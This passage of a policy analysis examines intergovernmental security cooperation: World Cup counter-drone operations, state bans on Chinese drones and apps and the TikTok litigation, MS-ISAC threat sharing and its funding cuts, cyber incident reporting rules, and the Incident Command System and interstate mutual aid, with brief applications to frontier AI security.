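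The FBI had detected about 1,600 drones in restricted airspace by July 15, according to Putman's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026). The White House (2026) reported that the World Cup ended without a major incident. In Kansas City, local police worked alongside FBI teams and used $14 million in federal money to buy sensors and handheld jammers. *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reported 22 drones detected there early in the tournament and 16 seized.

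These figures come from the agencies that ran the operation, and they don't show how well the defenses would work against a deliberate attack. CSIS found that the most likely threat was careless hobbyists, and that very few of the seizures by early July involved malicious pilots. A fine would not have deterred someone who wanted to attack a crowd, and officials expected to have only about 90 seconds to respond after detecting a drone. The figures are also weak evidence about the new local authority. The Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) credits the FBI and Homeland Security with all of the more than 700 seizures and gives no separate count for local police. The tournament is better evidence that federal and local officers can work in joint teams under federal command than that the new local authority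 works.

Training is one of the main constraints on expanding the program. By July 1, the FBI center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies. The homeland security secretary told Congress in June that more people wanted places than the center could take. The first round of grants also does not cover upkeep after September 2028, so some cities may let their equipment and skills lapse.

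Another difficulty is that agencies bought their equipment separately. The Department of Homeland Security warned in May that uncoordinated systems "can interfere with each other and leave critical gaps in coverage." One agency's jammer might knock out another's emergency radios. This is a coordination problem, because every agency would be better off with compatible equipment. The federal list of approved systems could help solve it if reviewers test the systems together as well as individually.

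On July 2, the FCC (2026), the federal radio regulator, authorized local agencies to use the radio frequencies that the listed systems need. CTIA, the trade group for wireless companies, asked the FCC to reconsider that and related actions. CTIA argues that FCC staff departed from the commissioners' interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Agencies Establish Framework for State, Local Counter-Drone Operations* (2026). The Justice and Homeland Security departments also invited comments on how long agencies should keep data and whether officers' certifications should expire.

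### Who may ban Chinese-made drones

Officials also fear that government drones made by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the American market, could send China images of sensitive sites. Florida passed a law in 2021 that led to a list of approved manufacturers, and in April 2023 state and local agencies had to stop flying drones from any other manufacturer. The rule grounded much of the fleet that police and firefighters relied on. Estimates put the fleet's value as high as about $200 million, and the legislature set aside $25 million for replacements. Many officers complained that the approved models cost more and did less. Arkansas, by contrast, gave its agencies several years to phase out their Chinese drones.

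Florida's agencies bore most of the cost of a measure partly meant to protect the whole country. They also lost equipment they used to find missing people, at least until they could replace it. Florida's rule covered only public agencies, so a farmer or a film crew in the state could still buy a DJI drone.

Federal restrictions cover much more of the market than state ones do. The defense act for fiscal 2024 barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones and, from December 2025, barred states and cities from buying them with federal grants. That same month the FCC stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, which keeps those models off the American market for all buyers. In July 2026 the FCC was considering further measures on component parts, and Holland & Knight (2026) expected it to adopt some version of them.

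The FCC's rule let people keep flying drone models the agency had already approved. This spares owners the sudden expense that Florida imposed on its agencies, but any security risk from those drones remains until they wear out. The federal approach is too slow if Florida was right about the danger, but if it was wrong, the state spent scarce public safety money replacing drones that worked.

### TikTok, DeepSeek and the limits on states

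States have also used their control over public equipment to restrict Chinese apps. South Dakota banned TikTok from state-owned devices in November 2022, and most states soon adopted similar rules. Congress banned TikTok from federal devices that December. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI chatbot became popular in January 2025, Texas banned it from state devices within days, and New York and Virginia followed in February.

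A state restricts apps on its own devices as an employer and owner of computers, much as a bank might decide what its staff can install. In December 2023 a federal judge upheld Texas's TikTok ban after researchers challenged its effect on public universities.

A state's control over its own spending still has limits. Massachusetts once tried to pressure Burma's military government by restricting state purchases from companies that did business there. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because it interfered with the sanctions policy Congress had entrusted to the president. A state that removes an app to protect its own files is in a much stronger legal position than one that uses its budget to punish a foreign government.

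Montana tried to ban TikTok for everyone in the state. Its 2023 law would have fined TikTok or an app store $10,000 each time a user in Montana opened the app or could download it, plus $10,000 for each day the violation continued. The legislature cited Chinese espionage and videos that encouraged children to do dangerous things. TikTok estimated that more than 380,000 people in Montana used the app every month.

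In *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana blocked Montana's TikTok ban before it took effect. Judge Donald Molloy found that TikTok and its users would probably succeed on each of their constitutional claims, the first of which concerned free speech. He wrote that the legislature had "used an axe" where it needed "a constitutional scalpel." The ban would have shut down an entire means of communication, although China could still get data on Montanans in other ways, such as buying it from brokers. The state had also passed a general privacy law in the same session.

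The second claim was preemption. Under the test the judge applied, a state law fails if it intrudes on the federal government's power over foreign affairs and has no serious claim to address a traditional state responsibility. Montana argued that it was protecting consumers, but the law's preamble was about Chinese spying, and the attorney general had told legislators that China was using TikTok as "an initial salvo" in a war it considered inevitable. Montana also pointed out that the federal government had labeled China a foreign adversary. The judge answered that a state may not conduct its own foreign policy even when it agrees with federal policy. He also found that the law probably conflicted with the federal government's negotiations with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company.

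*TikTok v. Montana* (Conley, 2024) explains that the remaining claim concerned the constitutional limit on state laws that burden interstate or foreign commerce. The court ruled against Montana, which had the support of Virginia and 17 other states. But the ruling was preliminary and came from a single trial court, and Montana had offered little evidence beyond news reports.

Chan (2024) argued that TikTok's victory was a bad sign for its chances against a federal ban, and he was right. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, giving weight to Congress's concern that China could collect data on some 170 million Americans. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 the American business passed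 to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20 percent.

Montana's TikTok law and the federal one fared differently in court, though both responded to Chinese access to data and both allowed TikTok to keep operating if ByteDance sold it to an acceptable buyer. Congress, unlike a state, has power over foreign affairs, and the federal government had better evidence to support its law. A state that wants to prevent the theft of AI models would therefore do better to require the same safeguards of every large developer, regardless of who the thief might be, than to pass a law aimed at China.

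### Companies as a third regulator

In both the United States and China, Wu argues, local governments share in AI policy with the central government, and technology companies increasingly act as regulators alongside them. Wu calls this "techno-federalism." Companies gain this influence because governments depend on their products and because they can exploit differences between jurisdictions' rules. National security adds to their influence by giving them a geopolitical role as well as a commercial one. Wu observes that most accounts of competition between the two countries treat it as a contest between democracy and autocracy, and considers this too simple.

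TikTok fits this account well. Before Congress passed its law, the company had responded to federal concerns by building internal systems to block foreign access to American data and hiring the American company Oracle to store it. TikTok wrote these security rules itself, to satisfy the government. Oracle then became one of the main investors in the joint venture. Drone makers had less formal influence. DJI dominated the market, which made Florida's policy expensive.

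The counter-drone program is a weaker example of industry regulating alongside government. Federal criminal law determined who could stop a drone, and federal agencies decide which equipment police may use. Industry's part has been selling and lobbying. Manufacturers pursued the host cities so eagerly that a federal official described the cities as being "bombarded with vendors," and CTIA is trying to change the rules on jamming.

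Wu's account also doesn't explain why Montana's law failed in court while the federal law survived. TikTok made similar free speech arguments against both. Against Montana, it also argued that national security was a federal matter, which was no help once the federal government acted. TikTok's influence could delay the sale and shape its terms, but which law survived depended on who the courts thought had authority over foreign threats.

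## Sharing threat information between governments

Sharing warnings is one of the easiest ways for governments to cooperate, because no government has to give up any power to do it. A state doesn't need permission to tell its neighbors that hackers have broken into its computers, whereas local police needed a new federal statute before they could jam a drone. Warnings still often arrive late, go to the wrong office or reach someone who can't act on them.

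### How a warning travels

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, collects reports of attacks from its members and sends them warnings. Banks and electric utilities have their own centers. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs one for state and local governments, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC).

Suppose a county's network starts sending data overnight to an unfamiliar computer abroad. A sensor on the county's internet connection may flag the traffic because the address is on a list of known attackers, or an employee may notice it in the morning. The county sends the address and a copy of any suspicious file to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). Analysts there check whether other members have seen the same thing and compile details that other computers can search for, such as the address and a digital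 fingerprint of the file. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, they also use data from commercial firms and other centers, and remove stale or inaccurate entries. Members receive the result as a written alert or as a feed that their security software reads automatically. Members' staff may still have to search old logs, install a software update or disconnect a machine.

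In 2016, sharing threat information helped reveal that an attack on one state was part of a national campaign. That July, staff at the Illinois election board noticed unusual traffic to the state's voter registration database, which Russian military hackers had broken into. On August 18, the FBI sent other states a list of internet addresses that the attackers had used. The Department of Homeland Security and MS-ISAC then asked states to look for those addresses in their logs. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's later investigation, these searches and MS-ISAC's own sensors found connections to those addresses in 20 more states. Most of this activity was scanning, in which attackers look for weak points without getting in.

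The same case shows how information sharing can fail. The warning took about five weeks, while an attacker can switch to a new address in minutes. Federal agencies were still keeping Russia's responsibility secret, so the warning left it out and looked like a routine alert. Homeland Security dealt with whoever ran the affected network, and some states' chief election officials did not learn until September 2017 that their state had been a target.

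Private companies may also hesitate to report threats because a report to the government might become evidence in a lawsuit. Small governments may have nobody to read the alerts they receive. Even if detection, reporting, analysis, delivery and action each succeed 80 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, only about a third of attacks lead to a warning that someone acts on. Making one of the five steps perfect raises that to only 41 percent.

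### How the states came to join

MS-ISAC dates from the early 2000s and began receiving federal money in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). The money let it offer members free services, including a security operations center and help responding to attacks.

Election officials were more suspicious of federal help. In August 2016 the homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, offered to help states secure their voting systems and said the government might classify them as critical infrastructure, like dams and power plants. Several state officials saw this as a step toward federal control of elections. Georgia's secretary of state, Brian Kemp, declined the help. Johnson went ahead with the classification in January 2017, and the next month the National Association of Secretaries of State passed a resolution opposing it.

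The classification gave states priority when they asked the department for help, but it didn't let the department regulate elections. The department then formed a council with election officials, and state and local members held most of the seats. In 2018 the Center for Internet Security used federal money to open a separate election center. By that November's elections, all fifty states and more than a thousand local offices had joined the center. The evidence of Russian activity probably persuaded some officials. It must also have helped that membership was free, that a nonprofit ran the center, and that states that joined didn't have to follow anyone's instructions.

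### Losing the federal money

The federal government stopped funding the election center in February 2025. In March it announced a $10 million cut to MS-ISAC, whose remaining federal support ended that September, as Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reported. The Center for Internet Security had been spending more than $1 million a month of its own money to keep services going, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*, but it couldn't do so indefinitely and began charging for membership.

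On the day federal funding ended, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By June 2026 it had 5,618, a drop of about 70 percent, Cybersecurity Dive found. Only 21 states and two territories remained. About 2,700 local organizations had their own memberships, and another 2,895 belonged because their state paid for them.

Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access as a result. Kentucky left after comparing the center with its own programs and deciding that membership was not worth the price. Kentucky's decision is the best argument for the cut, because states should be willing to pay for the service if it is valuable, and a state with a strong program of its own may not need it.

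But a state that makes this calculation counts only what it gets from the center, not what its own sensors and reports contribute to everyone else. A matching grant could pay for that contribution. So far, the loss to the remaining members seems small. In June the center still collected data from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before, and its chief executive said the quality of its information had not fallen. The organizations that left bear most of the loss. The center was giving free or discounted membership to 254 of its 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million.

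It is hard to tell how many attacks the center prevents, because its figures on members, sensors and alerts measure only its activity. Comparing the places that left the center with those that stayed would help, but it would need care, because many that left are short of money and would probably have weaker defenses anyway.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that had funded the center, promised to support states directly with grants, tools and expertise (Help Net Security, *CISA says it will fill the gap*). But the administration was also shrinking the agency. In September 2026, CISA was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has drafted a bill to restore MS-ISAC's funding. State and local governments can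 now use a federal cybersecurity grant to pay for MS-ISAC membership (Center for Internet Security, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*).

New groups are also forming, including a center for water utilities that opened in August 2026 after cyberattacks linked to Iran. By late November, utilities in 26 states had signed up (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). More than 100 of the country's tens of thousands of water systems had contacted the center.

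### Legal protection for companies that share

A hacked company that shares what it knows may expose customers' data and reveal that its defenses failed. If it shares information with a competitor, it may also worry about antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses these concerns. Companies can't be sued for sharing technical signs of an attack if they follow the act's rules, which require them to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The act also gives them an antitrust exemption and exempts what they share from disclosure under public-records laws. Regulators, including state regulators, may not use the information to punish a company's lawful activities.

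The act overrides state laws that restrict the sharing it permits, which is a narrow use of preemption. It doesn't require anyone to share, and it doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over the breach itself, such as customers' claims that the company should have guarded their data better.

Congress gave the act a ten-year term and has extended it only for short periods since that term ended. The act expired on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it on November 12, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). It lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026. A February law extended it to September 30, and a stopgap spending law then extended it to December 11. According to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026), the House introduced another spending bill on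 December 8 that would extend the act again.

Most members of Congress who have worked on the act want a longer renewal. A House committee voted unanimously to extend it through 2035, and a bipartisan Senate bill would extend it for about as long. Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal unless it also bans federal pressure on social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, accused him of confusing the act with the agency that shares its initials, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Industry groups have asked Congress to renew the act through the annual defense bill instead, and one federal AI bill would also renew it. Paul's chairmanship ends in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who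 is expected to succeed him, co-sponsored a ten-year renewal.

Industry groups had warned that companies would share much less if the act lapsed. Michael Daniel, head of an alliance of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change," though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. His members already share information routinely, so a hospital with cautious lawyers might have reacted more strongly. Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA, which he blamed on staff and budget cuts. If he is right, the staff shortage did more damage over that year than the gaps in legal protection.

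Daniel also wants Congress to update the act's definitions for AI. One of his examples is a distillation attack, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to train a copy. He thinks there is a good argument that the current wording already covers much of what AI companies need to share, but that a company's lawyers would be more comfortable if the act named such attacks.

### The Senate's case against fusion centers

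States and cities set up fusion centers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that police and analysts from different agencies could combine what they knew about terrorism and other crime. There were more than 70 centers by 2012. The Department of Homeland Security helped pay for them and posted officers there to send useful information to Washington.

In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of a two-year bipartisan inquiry into the Department of Homeland Security's work with fusion centers. Its staff interviewed officials, examined spending records and read all 610 draft intelligence reports that the department's officers had filed from the centers between April 2009 and April 2010. Reviewers at the department had canceled 188 of them, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or risked violating civil liberties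 rules. Of the 386 unclassified reports the department published, only 94 had any connection to terrorism. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped stop an active plot. The department couldn't say how much it had spent on the centers, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

One of the inquiry's examples was a false report of a cyberattack. In November 2011 the Illinois fusion center reported that a hacker in Russia had broken into a water utility's control system and burned out a pump. Homeland Security's intelligence office repeated the claim. The FBI and the department's cybersecurity specialists then found no sign of an intrusion. A contractor for the utility had logged in months earlier while on vacation in Russia, and the pump had failed on its own. A phone call to the contractor, whose username was in the logs, would have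 cleared this up before the center issued its report.

The department called the inquiry outdated, inaccurate and misleading. It said the investigators had focused on reports sent to Washington and overlooked the help the centers gave local police. Joe Lieberman, who chaired the full committee, also rejected the main conclusion. He cited cases in which fusion centers had helped federal investigators, including that of Najibullah Zazi, who had planned to bomb the New York subway.

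The subcommittee accepted that the centers might be useful in ordinary criminal cases and disasters, though it had not set out to measure this. Its evidence on the narrower question is strong because the staff read every report from a 13-month period instead of relying on a few examples. Officers were writing reports that their headquarters often considered worthless. A center that measures its success by the number of warnings it sends, whether about terrorism or AI, could easily repeat this mistake.

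### One attack, many reports

Companies that suffer a cyberattack may have to report it to several federal agencies. Congress created a council in 2022 to reduce the duplication, and the Department of Homeland Security published its findings in September 2023, with advice from the leaders of 33 departments and agencies. The department counted 52 reporting requirements in effect or proposed (*DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, 2023), of which 45 were already in effect at 22 agencies (IT Brew, *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds*, 2023). It recommended common definitions, deadlines and triggers for reporting.

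Three years later, there has been little progress. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private companies, 48 of which required them to report incidents. GAO compiled its list differently from Homeland Security, so the two counts don't show whether the number has risen. No company is subject to all 48, but 15 apply in financial services, and GAO judged that many of the rules could require the same information twice. As of May 2026, Homeland Security had not reported what it had done about its own recommendations. A separate forum of regulators, meant to make their rules consistent, had been inactive since late 2024.

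At a panel in July, financial firms told GAO that one incident might require a report within 72 hours to the agency that supervises credit unions and another within four business days under securities rules, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. The two requirements also define an incident differently. Companies in earlier panels said that this paperwork took time away from dealing with the attack.

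There are good reasons for some of the differences. Securities regulators want investors to know about a serious loss, while CISA wants technical details in time to warn other potential victims. Agencies with different purposes can still share a form. Ampyx Cyber points out that electric utilities may already use an Energy Department form for a report that their industry's reliability rules require.

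Congress also ordered a broader reporting rule in 2022, in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Once the rule takes effect, companies in critical industries will have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. The law leaves other reporting requirements in place, but a company can skip the report to CISA if it already gives another agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule, and only if that agency has agreed to pass the information on. The number of these agreements will largely determine whether the law reduces duplicate reporting or adds to it.

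CISA proposed the CIRCIA incident reporting rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It then aimed for May 2026, but a lapse in funding forced it to postpone meetings with industry until June. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10. Until it takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said officials paid a lot of attention to aligning the final rule with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

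The 2024 proposal would also cover state and local governments with at least 50,000 residents, which may or may not be constitutional. In *Printz*, the case about background checks, the Supreme Court left open whether Congress may require states simply to provide information. If a state refused to report and won in court, CISA would have to rely on voluntary reporting again.

Congress could instead write a single reporting framework into law, an option that the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes. This would settle the definitions the agencies have not managed to agree on. Meanwhile, reporting duties for frontier AI developers are adding more definitions and deadlines.

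### What sharing can do without a common authority

Voluntary sharing works best when the recipient wants to prevent the attack and lacks only the information to do so. The 20 states that found the attackers' addresses in 2016 needed a list and a reason to look, but no order to search. A frontier developer that discovered how a thief was getting into its systems could likewise warn other developers, although it might hesitate to admit a theft to its rivals.

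Threat information is much less useful to a county that can't afford to act on it. The county may know exactly which machine is vulnerable and still have no technician to fix it. Small governments are often short of money and staff. In a September 2026 survey, state technology officials again listed unreliable funding and scarce local resources among their main concerns, according to StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026). Another warning won't solve a cooperation problem either, because the governments involved may already know the risks.

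A sharing center also can't settle who is in charge. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix a dangerous flaw by a set date, but it can only advise states and cities to do so. If a state and a federal agency disagree about whether to shut down a compromised system, MS-ISAC can give both the same evidence but has no authority to decide.

But legal authority alone is not enough. CISA has had a mandate from Congress since 2022 and still has no reporting rule in force. MS-ISAC, which could not compel anyone to join, recruited more than 18,000 members because it offered something useful for free. It shrank within months when governments had to pay.

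## Common emergency procedures and conditions on federal money

Agencies that receive a warning still have to respond together, often when none of them can give the others orders. American firefighters developed a way to do this after wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 buildings and burned more than half a million acres over 13 days in 1970. The agencies cooperated as well as they could, but poor communication and coordination hampered them, according to *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, a timeline from FIRESCOPE, the joint program that later tackled these problems.

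The crews' radios were often incompatible, and their terminology differed. "Tanker" could mean a plane to one crew and a truck to another. Some supervisors had too many people reporting to them, and lines of authority were unclear. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists these failures along with unclear or missing objectives, which it describes as probably the worst.

In 1971 Congress gave the Forest Service money to design a better system. The Forest Service worked with two California state agencies, three county fire departments and the Los Angeles city department in a program called FIRESCOPE, and each agency kept its own legal authority. They agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976. Their leaders signed a commitment to use the new system in 1978, according to a record of decisions from FIRESCOPE (1981). In 1982 the agencies held an exercise that simulated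 several large fires at once. The work took about a decade, even though the agencies had federal money, a familiar hazard and a recent disaster to motivate them.

### How the Incident Command System works

The result was the Incident Command System (ICS), which divides any emergency response into five functions: command, operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. One person may handle all five at a small fire, but at a large one the incident commander appoints a chief for each of the other four. The commander sets the objectives and approves a written action plan so that crews from different agencies work toward the same ends.

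In the Incident Command System, everyone has one supervisor, and each supervisor directs only a few people. *Introduction to the Incident Command System* puts the workable range at three to seven and the ideal at five. With five people under each supervisor, one commander, five section heads and 25 team leaders can direct 125 firefighters. Adding another layer of supervisors raises that to 625 without giving anyone more than five people to direct.

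Choosing a single commander is harder when several agencies have legal authority over the same emergency, so ICS uses unified command. If a fire spreads from a national forest into a city, a federal fire officer and the city's fire chief agree on one set of objectives and one plan. Neither commands the other, and each remains responsible to their own agency.

State and federal officials used unified command in Mississippi after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* judged it a success and identified four criteria for deciding who belongs in the command: authority, working in the same place, equal standing and a common understanding of the situation. Officials also extended joint decision-making to lower levels of the response. They did not resolve how two senior federal officials should divide their roles, or how to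 include parts of the Defense Department.

The designers of the Incident Command System wanted agencies to use it for routine incidents as well as disasters. Firefighters who use its terms at kitchen fires already know them when a disaster happens. AI security has few routine emergencies, so staff would have to learn the procedures by responding to ordinary cyberattacks and taking part in exercises.

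### Making adoption a condition of grants

The Incident Command System (ICS) spread widely among fire agencies during the 1980s, but many police forces, hospitals and city governments didn't use it. Urgent Communications' *Don't wait for Armageddon* recounts that the 9/11 Commission recommended making homeland security money conditional on adopting ICS. A 2003 presidential directive ordered the creation of the National Incident Management System (NIMS), a framework with ICS at its center. From fiscal year 2005, states and local governments had to adopt NIMS to receive federal preparedness grants.

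This condition was closely related to the purpose of the money, so it was easier to defend legally than the administration's later attempt to tie broadband money to state AI laws. It also required little of states that already wanted their agencies to work together. States faced a coordination problem, and the grants gave them all a reason to start at about the same time.

A grant officer can check whether a county has adopted NIMS more easily than whether its staff could run a command post in a real disaster. The trade journal Domestic Preparedness argued that federal rules had drawn more attention to formal adoption than to competence. It cited a Johns Hopkins University review of Baltimore's response to unrest in April 2015, a decade after the grant condition began. The reviewers found deficiencies in the city's training and use of ICS and urged the police to apply the system's basic rules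 on chain of command.

### Settling liability and payment in advance

The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC), an agreement among states, settles before a disaster who pays when one state sends an ambulance crew to another and who is liable if the ambulance hits someone. Common procedures don't determine either. Southern governors created EMAC's predecessor after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and then opened it to every state. Congress consented to the compact in 1996, and each member has to pass the same text as state law.

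GAO's *Emergency Management Assistance Compact* (2007) explains the compact's terms. If someone sues, visiting responders count as agents of the state they are helping. If they are hurt, their home state provides workers' compensation. The state receiving help must recognize their professional licenses. It also repays the cost of the mission, but the home state pays first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Personnel and Hurricane Response Efforts* (2024).

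A governor starts the process by declaring an emergency. The state's officials then describe what they need, other states offer help, and the requesting and assisting states sign an agreement on the details before anyone deploys. States may refuse to help. Because a state that helps can expect repayment, it has less reason to leave the work to others.

After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, states sent about 66,000 people through the compact, including about 46,500 from the National Guard. On September 10, less than two weeks after Katrina hit, more than half of out-of-state responders had come through the compact. For Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, states sent 6,287 people, according to EMAC, including Ohio emergency dispatchers who answered calls in Buncombe County, North Carolina. NEMA's *EMAC Committee* (2025), a presentation from the state emergency managers' association that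 runs the compact, reports that the six positions there handled more than 1,200 calls a day in the first week.

The 2005 deployment also exposed weaknesses. Mississippi health officials required a visiting medical team to fill in extra license applications that the compact made unnecessary. Local officials in southern Mississippi didn't know that teams from Florida and New York were coming, so the teams spent critical time explaining the compact to them. A National Guard unit from South Carolina told GAO that it "wasted valuable time" waiting for assignments. Many of the people who had to apply the terms that state legislatures had agreed on had never heard of them. Florida had similar trouble in 2004, but it had procedures for receiving outside help by the time Katrina approached.

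Repayment was also slow. EMAC reports that it used to take more than a year but now takes weeks after the receiving state has complete paperwork. Getting that paperwork can still be difficult. After the 2023 Maui wildfires, 24 states sent Hawaii 269 people at a cost of about $10 million, and NEMA's presentation lists getting those states' repayment documents within 45 days as a problem.

Mutual aid works only while some states have people to spare. States told GAO that they probably couldn't rely on one another in an influenza pandemic. In 2024, Florida's National Guard had to withdraw help it had offered under the compact because Hurricane Milton was heading for Florida, according to the military news service DVIDS (2024). A cyberattack on software that every state uses could create the same shortage. NEMA (2024) recorded about 540 people in an Air National Guard network who were available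 for state cyber incidents, including through the compact, which might be plenty for one state but far too few if all fifty needed help.

### Training and trust

The best-known academic criticism of NIMS came soon after the grant condition took effect. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined nine disasters to which federal urban search and rescue teams had responded. They found that ICS worked best when its users already belonged to a community, the tasks were routine for them, and few new groups or improvised ways of working emerged. They called ICS a partial solution and predicted that using it as a comprehensive system for every disaster would probably not work as intended.

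These conditions help explain why firefighters do well with ICS. They train together and share a profession, and most large fires require skills they use on small ones. A flood, by contrast, may bring together nurses, engineers, church volunteers and soldiers who have never met. The nine cases show that ICS's performance depends heavily on who is using it, though they can't show how the same responses would have gone without it.

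*The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan 2008, a working paper published in a journal in 2009) reaches a compatible conclusion from case studies. ICS is formally a hierarchy with one chain of command, but in practice it coordinates a network of organizations that share authority and sometimes fight over it, so trust has to supplement the formal rules. At the Pentagon on September 11, 2001, for example, the county fire department took command alongside FBI agents whom its officers already knew from joint planning and exercises.

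In a separate review, GAO found that no exercise before Hurricane Katrina had called for a major deployment of military forces. As a result, federal, state and local responders didn't know what kinds of help the military might provide or when it would arrive.

Similar problems appeared in North Carolina in 2024, nearly twenty years after the grant condition began. The *Hurricane Helene After Action Review*, which the state commissioned from McChrystal Group, drew on 65 interviews and a survey of about 100 responders. It praised the mutual aid from other states and the search and rescue work, but found gaps in ICS skills at the state and county levels. Only 31 percent of those surveyed agreed that the state's emergency agency had given them adequate training, and several state agencies were unsure of their duties. The storm knocked out phones and internet service, and heavy use then overloaded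 the emergency radio system. Search teams used two separate mapping systems, and some homes got three or four visits from crews checking on the same people.

The survey was small and recorded opinions, so it can't show how much better training would have helped. The duplicate visits are more concrete evidence. Every team wanted to find survivors and had the authority to search, but the teams had no shared record of where others had already looked.

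### What these arrangements supplied

GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) draws on research, interviews and earlier audits to list eight practices that help agencies work together. GAO wrote the current list for federal agencies but has recommended similar practices for state and local governments and for companies. Common outcomes come first on the list, although GAO does not prescribe an order. The table applies the practices to ICS and the compact.

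| GAO practice | Incident Command System | Assistance compact |
|---|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | Written objectives for each incident | Fast help across state lines |
| Ensure accountability | One supervisor for each person | Reviews after major disasters |
| Bridge organizational cultures | Common terms and routine use | The same law in every member state |
| Identify and sustain leadership | An incident commander or unified command | An elected task force and permanent staff |
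| Clarify roles and responsibilities | Five functions with defined jobs | Set rules on liability, injury and repayment |
| Include relevant participants | A liaison officer for outside agencies | National Guard and civilian responders |
| Leverage resources and information | Staff who track crews and equipment | A shared system for requests and offers |
| Develop and update written agreements | An action plan | A signed agreement for each mission |

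Both arrangements are strong on written agreements and formal roles, which legislators and managers can settle in advance. They are weaker on accountability, because a clear chain of supervision doesn't show whether the response saved more lives than it otherwise would have. In 2007 GAO urged the compact's managers to measure their performance better. The failures in Mississippi and North Carolina mostly concerned participants and information, such as local officials who hadn't heard of the compact.

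Shared outcomes were relatively easy to define because almost everyone wants to put out a fire or rescue people from a flood. Governments sometimes disagree about the outcome, however, and GAO found that some collaborative groups may need to stop operating if they can't agree on one.

### Moving preparedness costs to the states

In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for state and local governments to play a larger role in preparedness. E&E News' *North Carolina blames itself, not FEMA, for Hurricane Helene failures* reported that he has also suggested eliminating the Federal Emergency Management Agency and has cited the response to Helene in his attacks on it. North Carolina's review didn't mention the agency and dealt only with state and local shortcomings.

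The North Carolina review offers some support for having states pay more. It found that the state relied too heavily on a federal preparedness grant to pay its own emergency staff, which left less for counties, and it recommended dedicated state funding. A state that pays for its own emergency managers can plan years ahead instead of waiting for the next grant, and its voters know who is responsible if the office is understaffed.

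But trained responders also benefit other states, since the compact lets them work across state lines. Repayment covers the cost of a mission but not the years of training before it. A matching grant could help pay for that training. Some states may respond to federal cuts by doing without, as many did when MS-ISAC began charging for membership. Federal agencies would also lose influence over how states prepare, because they can't attach conditions to grants they no longer offer.

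### Agreeing that there is an emergency

The compact takes effect when a governor declares an emergency, and ICS begins when someone takes command of an incident. It is usually clear when a wildfire calls for these steps, but an AI emergency could be much harder to recognize. Suppose a developer finds signs that someone has copied one of its frontier models, but nobody has used the copy in an attack. Federal officials might want to keep the theft secret while they investigate, and a governor might want to warn hospitals and utilities. Common terms and a clear chain of command would help them carry out either plan, but they would need some other way to choose between the two.

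The agencies in a unified command might also lack the power to act, because the command only combines the authority they already have. If none of them can legally order a developer to shut down a model, the incident commander can't either.

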